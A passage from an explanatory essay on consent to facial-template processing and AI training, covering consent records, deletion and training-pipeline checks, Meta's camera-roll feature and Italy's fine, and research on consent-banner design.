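The Board's example of a fashion newsletter suggests that losing the albums isn't a penalty for withdrawing consent. In the example, a reader lets the retailer collect their shopping preferences and gets personalised discounts, then withdraws consent and gets general discounts again. The Board sees no detriment in this, because the reader has lost only a permissible incentive. The photo app has an even better reason to remove the albums, because it can't keep them up to date without templates. But it would be a penalty if the app also lowered the quality of the user's paintings.

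### Keeping a record

The company has to be able to prove consent, and a field in a database that says "yes" proves very little. A more useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Account | 48213 |
| Request | Face grouping, version 3, English |
| Shown | 3 March 2027, 14:02 |
| Answer | "Yes, I consent to this use of my biometric data", 14:03 |
| Withdrawn | 9 May 2027, 18:40 |
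| Templates deleted | 9 May 2027, 18:41; last backup expires 8 June |

The company also keeps one copy of each version of the screen, including its layout, so that it can show what user 48213 saw without storing a screenshot for every user. The Board warns that the duty to prove consent shouldn't lead companies to collect excessive additional data. A selfie taken at the moment of consent would be strong evidence, but it would create another sensitive record.

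A company should keep proof of consent for as long as the processing lasts. After that, the Board allows companies to keep it only while strictly necessary for a legal obligation or legal claims. China's standard sets a fixed three-year period for logs of sensitive data processing. A company can follow both rules more easily if the logs contain no templates or pictures.

### When the purpose changes

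Suppose the company later wants to let people unlock the app with their face, using the templates it already has. The earlier consent covers only grouping, so the company has to ask again. Users who ignore the new request keep their albums, and the company doesn't use their templates for unlocking. A message saying "By continuing to use the app, you agree" wouldn't meet the standard.

The company may need new consent even if the purpose stays the same. According to the European Data Protection Board, consent is no longer valid if the processing changes considerably. Moving templates from people's phones to the company's servers would probably be a considerable change, but correcting a spelling mistake in the request wouldn't. This is why the record includes a version number.

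The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but the Board recommends refreshing it at appropriate intervals. This advice applies to people who have already consented, so it doesn't conflict with China's rule against repeatedly asking people who have refused. For example, a product could send an annual reminder that face grouping is on, with the switch beside it, only to people who had agreed to the feature.

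### Deleting templates and keeping pictures out of training

When a user turns grouping off, the company stops making templates and deletes the existing ones, including copies on other devices and with its hosting firm. It should also delete the groups, because they were made from the templates, except any that the user chooses to save as ordinary albums. It can keep the photos, which it stores under the contract.

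Deletion is harder in backups because companies often can't remove just one person's data from them. They can instead let each backup expire after 30 days and keep a list of deletions to repeat if they restore one. Under China's standard, deleted sensitive data must not be recoverable, and companies should check that their deletion methods work.

A company can record someone's refusal and still train on their data. Suppose the app saves consent choices in its accounts database, while the training team copies new portraits every Sunday. If someone withdraws consent on Monday, their portraits are still in Sunday's copy, and the team will train on them unless its software checks the person's choice again.

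To prevent this, the company can attach a label to each portrait that lists its permitted uses. The software that assembles the training data checks the user's current answer just before training starts and leaves out any picture without a recorded yes. Crops, captions and embeddings need the same label as the original picture, or the company will repeat Apple's mistake with Siri transcripts. The company should also list which pictures it used in each training run. Without this list, it can't tell a user whether their withdrawal came in time.

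Someone has to check that these measures work. China's standard calls for audits of sensitive data logs at least once a month, which could reveal a training job that accessed pictures it shouldn't have. It also calls for an impact assessment before a company launches an application that processes sensitive data.

### When it makes sense to ask twice

The European Data Protection Board describes a two-step method for explicit consent. The person first makes a statement of agreement, which shows what they agreed to, and then confirms it with a link or a code. The confirmation makes it less likely that someone consents by accident, and it provides some evidence that the account holder answered. For example, a child who has borrowed a parent's phone might tap "Yes" but might not be able to open the parent's email on another device.

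Asking for consent in two steps seems reasonable before a chatbot imports someone's medical records, because one mistaken tap could expose years of diagnoses. The Board gives the example of a cosmetic surgery clinic that asks for an electronic signature before sending a patient's records to another expert. For face grouping, one clear button is probably enough. A second step would add to click fatigue, and the user can undo a mistake by turning the feature off.

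The company should ask for confirmation only after someone consents. Asking "Are you sure?" only when people refuse pressures them. Withdrawing consent can take one tap even if giving it takes two, because the GDPR doesn't require consent to be as easy to give as to withdraw.

### Measuring faces on the phone

The company could avoid some of these questions by measuring and matching faces entirely on the phone. It would then probably not need the written release in Illinois or the extra Chinese consent for uploading faces, although it might still need consent in China to group them. It could also replace the sentence about servers in its request with "The measurements never leave your phone", which is shorter and more reassuring.

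On-device processing helps less in the EU. Under the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, a company needs consent to read information on someone's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, applied this rule to photo libraries in November 2026. In an announcement reproduced in imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), it said that any access to information on a smartphone requires free and informed consent, even if no data leave the phone and nobody suffers harm.

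An app that groups photos at the user's request has a good argument that it needs to read the library. That argument is much harder to make for an app that searches the library for suggestions nobody requested, as in the Garante's case.

### Meta's camera-roll prompt

The Garante's decision concerned one of two Facebook settings that are easy to confuse. According to Arab Times' *Meta rolls out AI photo editing suggestions for Facebook users*, both appear under "Camera roll sharing suggestions". The first lets Facebook suggest pictures from the phone while the user browses. The second, called cloud processing, lets Meta's AI create new content from the user's camera roll.

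Meta began testing cloud processing in the United States and Canada in 2025. When some users tried to create a Story, Meta asked them in a pop-up to let it select pictures they hadn't posted and upload them to its servers "on an ongoing basis", according to The Hacker News. Meta would use the pictures to suggest collages, recaps and restyled photos. *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns* (Farfan, 2025) quotes another part of the pop-up: "By tapping 'Allow,' you agree to Meta's AI Terms". The text then explained that Meta AI could analyse "media and facial features".

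Facebook's pop-up was better than a request hidden in its general terms, because it appeared before the processing started and told people that the upload would be ongoing. But tapping "Allow" also accepted the AI terms, which are a contract, and the European Data Protection Board doesn't accept consent given that way. A user who wanted collages couldn't allow the upload while rejecting those terms.

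Those terms also permitted more than Meta said it was doing. Users agreed to let Meta use personal information to "improve AIs and related technology", while a spokesperson told Farfan that Meta didn't use camera-roll pictures to improve AI models "in this test". Meta might use them to improve the suggestions, however. The spokesperson also said the feature was opt-in and that people could turn it off at any time.

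If the analysis of facial features can identify people, the pop-up would also have trouble meeting BIPA, which requires a notice to state how long the data will be kept. The Hacker News found it unclear how long Meta would keep it.

Meta announced a wider launch in the United States and Canada on 17 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Facebook introduces AI powered photo suggestions and automatic collages*. In its announcement, *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025), Meta said that it didn't use camera-roll media to improve its AI unless people edited the media with its AI tools or shared it. This exception is broad because the feature is designed to get people to edit and share their pictures. Someone who posts a collage for their family is unlikely to see that as a decision about AI training.

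The feature reached the EU and the United Kingdom in April 2026. Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026) again describes it as opt-in and says Meta doesn't use camera-roll pictures to target ads. It also says Meta improves its AI only with pictures that people choose to "publish or share" in interactions with its AI features. This exception appears narrower than the American one, but it's unclear whether posting a collage that Meta's AI suggested counts as such an interaction. The photo app's separate question about training would avoid this uncertainty.

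### Was the setting on by default?

N.C. Cooperative Extension, a university advice service, told readers in *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?* (June 2026) that the updated Facebook app had cloud processing on by default for all users. This contradicts Meta's account, but the page also describes what happens "if opted in", so it isn't strong evidence that Meta didn't ask users for consent.

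People may be confusing the two settings, because the Garante found that the older one, for suggestions while browsing, was on by default. They may also have tapped "Allow" months earlier and forgotten. Even so, cloud processing could still have been on by default for some users. Meta could settle individual cases by showing users when they agreed and what the screen said, using the kind of consent record described above.

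### The Italian fine

The Garante fined Meta €805 million over the browsing suggestions, which had been available since 2023. The decision covers about 20 million Android users in Italy, so the fine is roughly €40 per user, far more than in the Scatter Lab case. The total is still only about 0.47% of Meta's worldwide revenue.

Facebook requested gallery access through a single permission that covered the whole app and several functions. The message before the request mentioned only enabling "other features", so users couldn't tell that they were also authorising suggestions from their gallery. Full permission let the app read every picture on the phone, usually indefinitely, and neither users nor the Garante could verify which pictures it used.

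*Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* (Bradbury, 2026) reports Meta's reply that the feature works only after users grant the device permission, which they can change in their settings. But a device permission only determines what an app can read. It doesn't tell people what the company will do with the data, and someone may grant it just to post one holiday picture. Meta calls the fine "disproportionate" and has said it will appeal, according to *Italy fines Meta US$887 million over Android users' data access* (CNA, 2026).

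The Garante gave Meta 60 days to ask for consent to the feature in a separate and specific request. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the request must explain what the feature is for, that it accesses the gallery, and how to turn it off. Meta also has to keep the feature off by default, even for people who have already granted the permission. Meta had made some changes after the complaint, but the Garante considered them late and noted that they reached only people who updated the app. A developer that discovers a faulty consent screen should therefore also switch the feature off for users of old versions.

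Meta argued that the Irish regulator should handle the case, as it usually would under the GDPR. Italy's Garante disagreed because the ePrivacy rules don't have the GDPR's single lead regulator system (Stan, 2026, *Italy fines Meta €805m over Facebook gallery access*). An app that reads people's galleries across the EU could therefore face separate cases in several countries.

The decision didn't examine whether Meta trained AI on the pictures, which Meta denies. The Garante may investigate cloud processing separately, so the legality of the newer prompt in Europe remains undecided.

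### Common patterns compared

The table assumes that a company wants to make templates of its users' own faces and relies on consent, and that Illinois's act applies unless otherwise noted.

| Pattern | GDPR | China | South Korea | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "I agree" for terms and face data | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if the text omits the biometrics, the purpose or the storage period |
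| Separate pop-up that also accepts terms, like Meta's in 2025 | Fails, because one tap does two things | Fails, because it bundles authorisations | Fails, because each matter needs its own consent | May pass if the text contains the required facts |
| One switch for several unrelated purposes | Fails | Fails | Fails | May pass if the text states every purpose |
| Switch on by default | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, because nobody has signed |
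| The phone's own photo permission and nothing else | Fails, because it doesn't state the purpose | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate request that people must accept to use the app | Fails unless the service needs the data | Fails unless the service needs the data | Likely fails unless the service needs the data | Passes with the required facts and a signature |
| Matching on the phone without a request | Unsettled; reading the gallery may need consent | Likely fails | Unsettled if the company has no access to the templates | Probably outside the act |
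| Separate request for each purpose, with a real "no" and easy withdrawal | Passes if the consent is explicit | Passes if the company also shows that it needs the data | Passes if the request explains the effect of refusing | Passes with the required facts and a signature |

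## Do separate requests give people real control?

Separate requests give people a chance to refuse, and some people use it, but many answer out of habit or choose whatever takes the least effort. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with terms of service and cookie banners. Researchers have studied requests to measure people's faces or train AI on their chats much less.

### Unread terms and automatic clicks

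Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fake social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The policy would have taken an average adult about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Although 93% agreed to the terms, 98% missed clauses about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

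The same researchers later tested 500 people aged 50 or over, and 83% accepted terms that would have required them to give up a kidney or another organ, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

Some participants may have sensed that a made-up network couldn't really claim an organ. Even so, the reading times are good evidence for the European view that accepting terms doesn't indicate whether someone consents to face templates. They don't show that people would ignore four sentences on a separate screen, though shorter text may not be enough. In an online experiment with 183 people, new wording and a list of highlights led more people to look at the terms but didn't seem to help them remember what they had agreed to.

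People may also accept a request out of habit, even when it is short. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. The researchers attribute this to people having seen so many compulsory licence screens that they clicked without thinking. This suggests that the photo app's request to group faces shouldn't look like the "Accept the terms" screen that users have already tapped through.

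### How layout changes the answer

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. Some banners had a separate checkbox for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing. The optional boxes were already ticked for some visitors and empty for others. The researchers also obtained data from Cookiebot, which supplies similar banners to other websites. The table shows the share of people who accepted everything, among those who either accepted or declined everything.

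| | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German e-commerce site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% | 98.84% |

Neither 0.16% nor 83.55% can be the share of visitors who want to be tracked. Most people seem to have submitted whatever the banner already showed. This strongly supports the CJEU's rule against pre-ticked boxes, but it also means that when boxes start empty, some people are recorded as refusing when they wouldn't have minded. For sensitive data, wrongly recording a refusal seems the better mistake, because people can turn on photo grouping later but can't take back a portrait that has already trained a model.

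Utz and colleagues conclude that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites followed the GDPR's principles, with separate purposes and everything off by default. But when they showed visitors two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more people accepted than declined. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that AI developers who ask properly will get no data. The photo app's requests use two buttons, so its company needn't expect a consent rate close to zero.

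In the most thorough recent experiment, *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin recruited 563 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed randomly chosen consent banners on real websites and passed on people's answers where it could. When every option was equally easy to reach, 61% of answers during ordinary browsing were "accept all", and 24% of answers on websites the researchers assigned were refusals. Moving the "reject" button behind an extra click cut refusals there by 17.8 percentage points, or about three quarters. Changing the buttons' colours or order shifted acceptance by less than four percentage points.

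If this holds for other requests, regulators are right to care more about extra clicks than about how buttons are shaded, as France's authority did when it fined Google and Facebook. The study also found that about 52% of participants believed closing a banner rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. This supports treating a closed window as a "no".

In a smaller experiment with 40 mostly young and university-educated people, removing the "reject all" button from the first screen also raised acceptance, by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes, companies or both on that screen lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points. But participants agreed to some purposes or companies and not others in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

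Separate choices make a real difference to the few people who use them, even though that last figure suggests that almost nobody wants to choose among purposes. Farronato and colleagues also found selective answers to be rare, at about 3% when all the options were visible. But 83% of those selective answers allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, while only 7% allowed them for advertising.

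A button that accepts every purpose at once can undo much of the benefit of asking about each one separately. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose agreed to more purposes, remembered their choices less well and regretted them more often. An app that asked about face grouping and training on one screen, with "Yes to all" at the bottom, would probably get similar results.

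### From cookie banners to faces and chats

People in the American experiment spent about seven seconds on a banner and visited about 53 websites a week. Real banners can also be very complicated. A 2019 scan of 680 British websites found that those listing the outside companies involved named a median of 315. The photo app, by contrast, asks about one company and one purpose, probably once.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent works best when requests are infrequent, the possible harm is easy to imagine, and people have reason to take each decision seriously. Cookie banners fail all three conditions. Requests to measure faces are less frequent, and they may also do better on the other two conditions if they state plainly what a thief could do with a face template.

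Some evidence suggests that people answer more carefully when more is at stake. In the browser experiment, they were much less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites than on shopping sites. Farronato and colleagues also mention Apple's tracking prompt, which iPhone apps must show before they track people across other companies' apps. About 44% of users agreed as of 2024, compared with 61% for cookies. The researchers suspect that Apple's discouraging wording and the greater sensitivity of some phone data both contributed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from people taking more care.

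The photo app's request could also get more acceptances than a cookie banner, because the user sees it on opening an album that won't work without face templates. Cookie acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to the rates for face grouping. The effects of layout are more likely to apply to both, because they depend on users' effort and attention, and mentioning biometrics doesn't increase either. The size of those effects for face grouping is unknown.

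The evidence for consent fatigue is weaker than the many complaints about it suggest. Farronato and colleagues showed half their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and found no significant difference between the groups' answers. But the experiment lasted only a week, and people who have clicked through banners for years may already be as tired of them as they can get. The participants had also agreed to let researchers record their browsing, so they may care less about privacy than most people.

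*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) notes that research on privacy notices and choices in AI is still limited compared with research on phones and smart home devices. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI* (2025) collected chatbot users' complaints about training that was on by default and controls they couldn't find. One user had noticed that ChatGPT's training setting had a new name, which was missing from the guides for turning it off.

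A small experiment is more encouraging. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a chatbot panel that drew attention to sensitive details in what people typed. Without the panel, eight of ten participants showed no sign of considering privacy, and none did anything to protect it. With the panel, participants stopped to consider what they were sharing and took steps to protect their privacy.

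Ten people are too few to measure the size of the effect. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which computer science students used the chatbot first without the panel and then with it, so practice could account for part of any improvement. The panel also isn't a consent request. Still, the result suggests that someone typing the name of their antidepressant will think harder about training than someone setting up an account.

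### The case against relying on consent

The legal scholar Daniel Solove has criticised consent for more than a decade. In 2013 he gave the name "privacy self-management" to the American approach of granting people rights and leaving them to look after their own data. People have to weigh an immediate benefit against harms that may appear years later, when someone combines many pieces of data that each seemed harmless. A better consent screen for one app doesn't solve this problem, because the harm comes from combining the data.

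In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove goes further and argues that most consent to data use is a fiction. He would keep consent but have the law treat it as weak permission, which would allow only limited uses and which a regulator could overturn. A company relying on it would also have duties, such as not defying people's reasonable expectations and not exposing them to unreasonable risk. On this view, even a user who tapped "Yes, I consent" on a perfect request would have given the photo app's company only weak permission.

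Another objection is that nobody can foresee what a generative AI model will produce. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for a system that reads audiobooks. The resulting model could use the actor's voice to endorse a politician, give financial advice or utter hate speech. They conclude that people can agree to the use of their data in training but can't meaningfully consent to everything the model may later do with it. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people freely consent to a system that later narrows their options, for example by predicting that they are bad credit risks.

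This objection is strongest when a company asks for open-ended permission to train. It is much weaker for face grouping, where the output is an album that the user can judge. Even for training, a company that can't list every output can still promise limits. The audiobook company could agree to use the voice only for books and to block other uses. The actor would then consent to a known purpose, plus the risk that the company breaks its promise or loses control of the model.

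The lack of prior review is a better reason to doubt consent to AI training than the fact that a model's outputs are endless. People also accept unknown risks when they join a medical trial. But an ethics committee normally has to approve a trial before anyone asks a patient to sign, and no comparable review happens before an app shows a training request.

### What a separate request does even if few people read it

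Readers can accept most of this criticism and still want companies to ask separately, because separate requests let people who care about an issue refuse without giving up the product, even if most users don't share their concern. In the browser experiment, about a quarter of the answers on the assigned websites were refusals when the refuse button was in plain view. Under bundled consent, the people who refused would have had to either accept or stop using the product.

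A separate request also delays the user, which is usually a drawback but has some value when the data is sensitive. Someone who only wanted an oil painting may learn that the app can measure faces. The company also has to write down one purpose in plain words, which regulators, journalists and users can compare with what it does. The Korean regulator could tell that Apple had gone too far with Siri transcripts because Apple had asked only about recordings.

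The records can also work against users. A company with a log of "yes" answers has a good defence in court, even if most of those people tapped without reading. If courts treat that log as conclusive, separate consent mainly protects companies. Solove's proposal is attractive because it would keep the request and the log but stop companies from relying on them to justify an unreasonable use of data.

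Many people also doubt that refusing does anything. Utz and colleagues asked visitors to a website what would happen if they declined cookies. Of the 94 who answered, 28 thought they would lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. The respondents were a tiny, self-selected share of the site's visitors, but their answers show why Korea's rule on explaining the effect of refusing is useful. A promise that "the rest of the app will work as it does now" addresses the worry about losing access, but only enforcement can address the worry that a refusal will be ignored.

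### Korea's plan to ask less often

South Korea has some of the strictest consent rules, and its regulator, the PIPC, now thinks they need changing. In a consultation that ran from 6 to 31 August 2026, the PIPC (2026) said that people face repeated requests and privacy policies they barely understand, and that the resulting "consent fatigue" makes it harder for them to control their data. It also pointed to AI agents, which may connect to other agents and outside services as they plan and carry out tasks for a user. Each connection might require new consent. The commission said that robots and smart glasses also raise problems that the existing rules can't deal with. Lee (2026) reports that the regulator considers the consent-based approach increasingly ill-suited to AI.

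Choi (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the commission planned to publish its reform in December and then seek a bill. Under the reform, companies would no longer need new consent at each stage of processing ordinary data for a service the user requested, and could rely more on contracts or legitimate interests. An official said that separate consent for health, biometric and other sensitive data would remain as strict as it is now. The reform is separate from Korea's AI amendment, which the newspaper Segye Ilbo reports will take effect on 9 March 2027.

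The commission also held an online discussion with 1,333 participants. Choi reports that 88% had found repeated consent to be a formality, and 94% thought that clear notice and the right to refuse at any time mattered more than consent in advance. People who join a discussion about repeated consent are probably more annoyed by it than other people are. In the cookie experiments, though, most people stayed with whatever setting they were given. If training were on by default, a right to refuse later would leave nearly everyone in the training set.

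Keeping separate consent for sensitive data while dropping trivial requests is a sensible compromise, and it fits Richards and Hartzog's point about infrequent requests. But it doesn't solve the problem of agents. Someone who asks an agent to find a therapist and book an appointment sends health data to several companies within a minute. Because health data is sensitive, the plan would still require separate consent in this case, where the commission says it works badly. A single request for the whole booking might be workable if it listed the kinds of companies involved and ruled out other uses, but Korean law would have to allow consent to sharing data with recipients nobody can name in advance.

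### Bans, loyalty and collective decisions

A ban on a specific use protects bystanders and people who don't read consent requests. It works best when hardly anyone has a good reason to agree to the use, as with selling face templates, which Illinois already prohibits. It works poorly for face grouping, because some people love the feature and others hate it. Legislators also have to describe the forbidden use in advance, and companies can switch to a use the law doesn't mention.

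Richards and Hartzog favour a duty of loyalty, which would stop companies from using people's data, or designing products, in ways that conflict with those people's interests. Unlike a consent rule, it would still apply after the user consented. It could help users of a companion chatbot who agree to something while in distress, whom the UK's objective test of consent does not protect. But it is hard to decide what loyalty requires. The photo app's company could say that training on portraits serves its users by improving their paintings, and a user who objects to the training would disagree. Courts might need years to settle such questions, and until then companies would have less guidance than under a rule about checkboxes.

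*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that groups of people decide together, through a "consent assembly" of randomly chosen members who resemble the affected population in traits such as age and education. They would hear from the company and others, discuss the proposed use, and decide whether to allow it and on what conditions. The proposal is meant for cases such as training generative AI on existing data, where asking everyone is impractical. Assembly members would have time to understand the question, which almost no app user has.

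Nobody has yet tested the idea in practice. For sensitive data such as a diagnosis, an assembly's vote to allow training does little for a person who doesn't want theirs used. Under the GDPR, explicit consent also has to come from the person concerned. An assembly would be more useful for setting the conditions under which a company may ask for consent, with each person still free to refuse. This role would resemble that of an ethics committee in a medical trial.

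### Letting software answer

People could also state their preferences once and have software pass them on. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 per user per week more than the best possible system of banners, mostly because people would save time. Improving the banners would gain only about 60 cents over current American practice. In a May 2026 version, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin estimate that browser-level controls would bring two and a half times the benefit of banning manipulative designs, which seems to be a smaller advantage than before.

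These estimates don't apply well to sensitive data. The best banner in the researchers' model treats closing the window as acceptance, which European law forbids. The model also leaves out how one person's choice affects others. And a general preference is easier to state about cookies than about faces, since someone might trust their photo app with face templates but not trust a shop with them.

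An AI assistant could make finer distinctions by learning what its user tends to accept. In *SoK*, Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) reviewed 39 papers on such assistants. They point out that consent can't be fully automated because the GDPR requires a deliberate action by the person. Kyi and colleagues add that such an assistant needs a lot of data about its user to predict well. For example, it may need to know a person's diagnosis to predict that they would refuse to share it.

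The legal obstacle applies only to giving consent, so an assistant could refuse every request its user would clearly reject and show the user the few that remain. People might read requests if they saw fewer of them. But companies would have to obey the refusals. Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, failed partly because there was no way to enforce it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has some legal force in California, but Kyi and colleagues note that neither Chrome nor Safari offers it.
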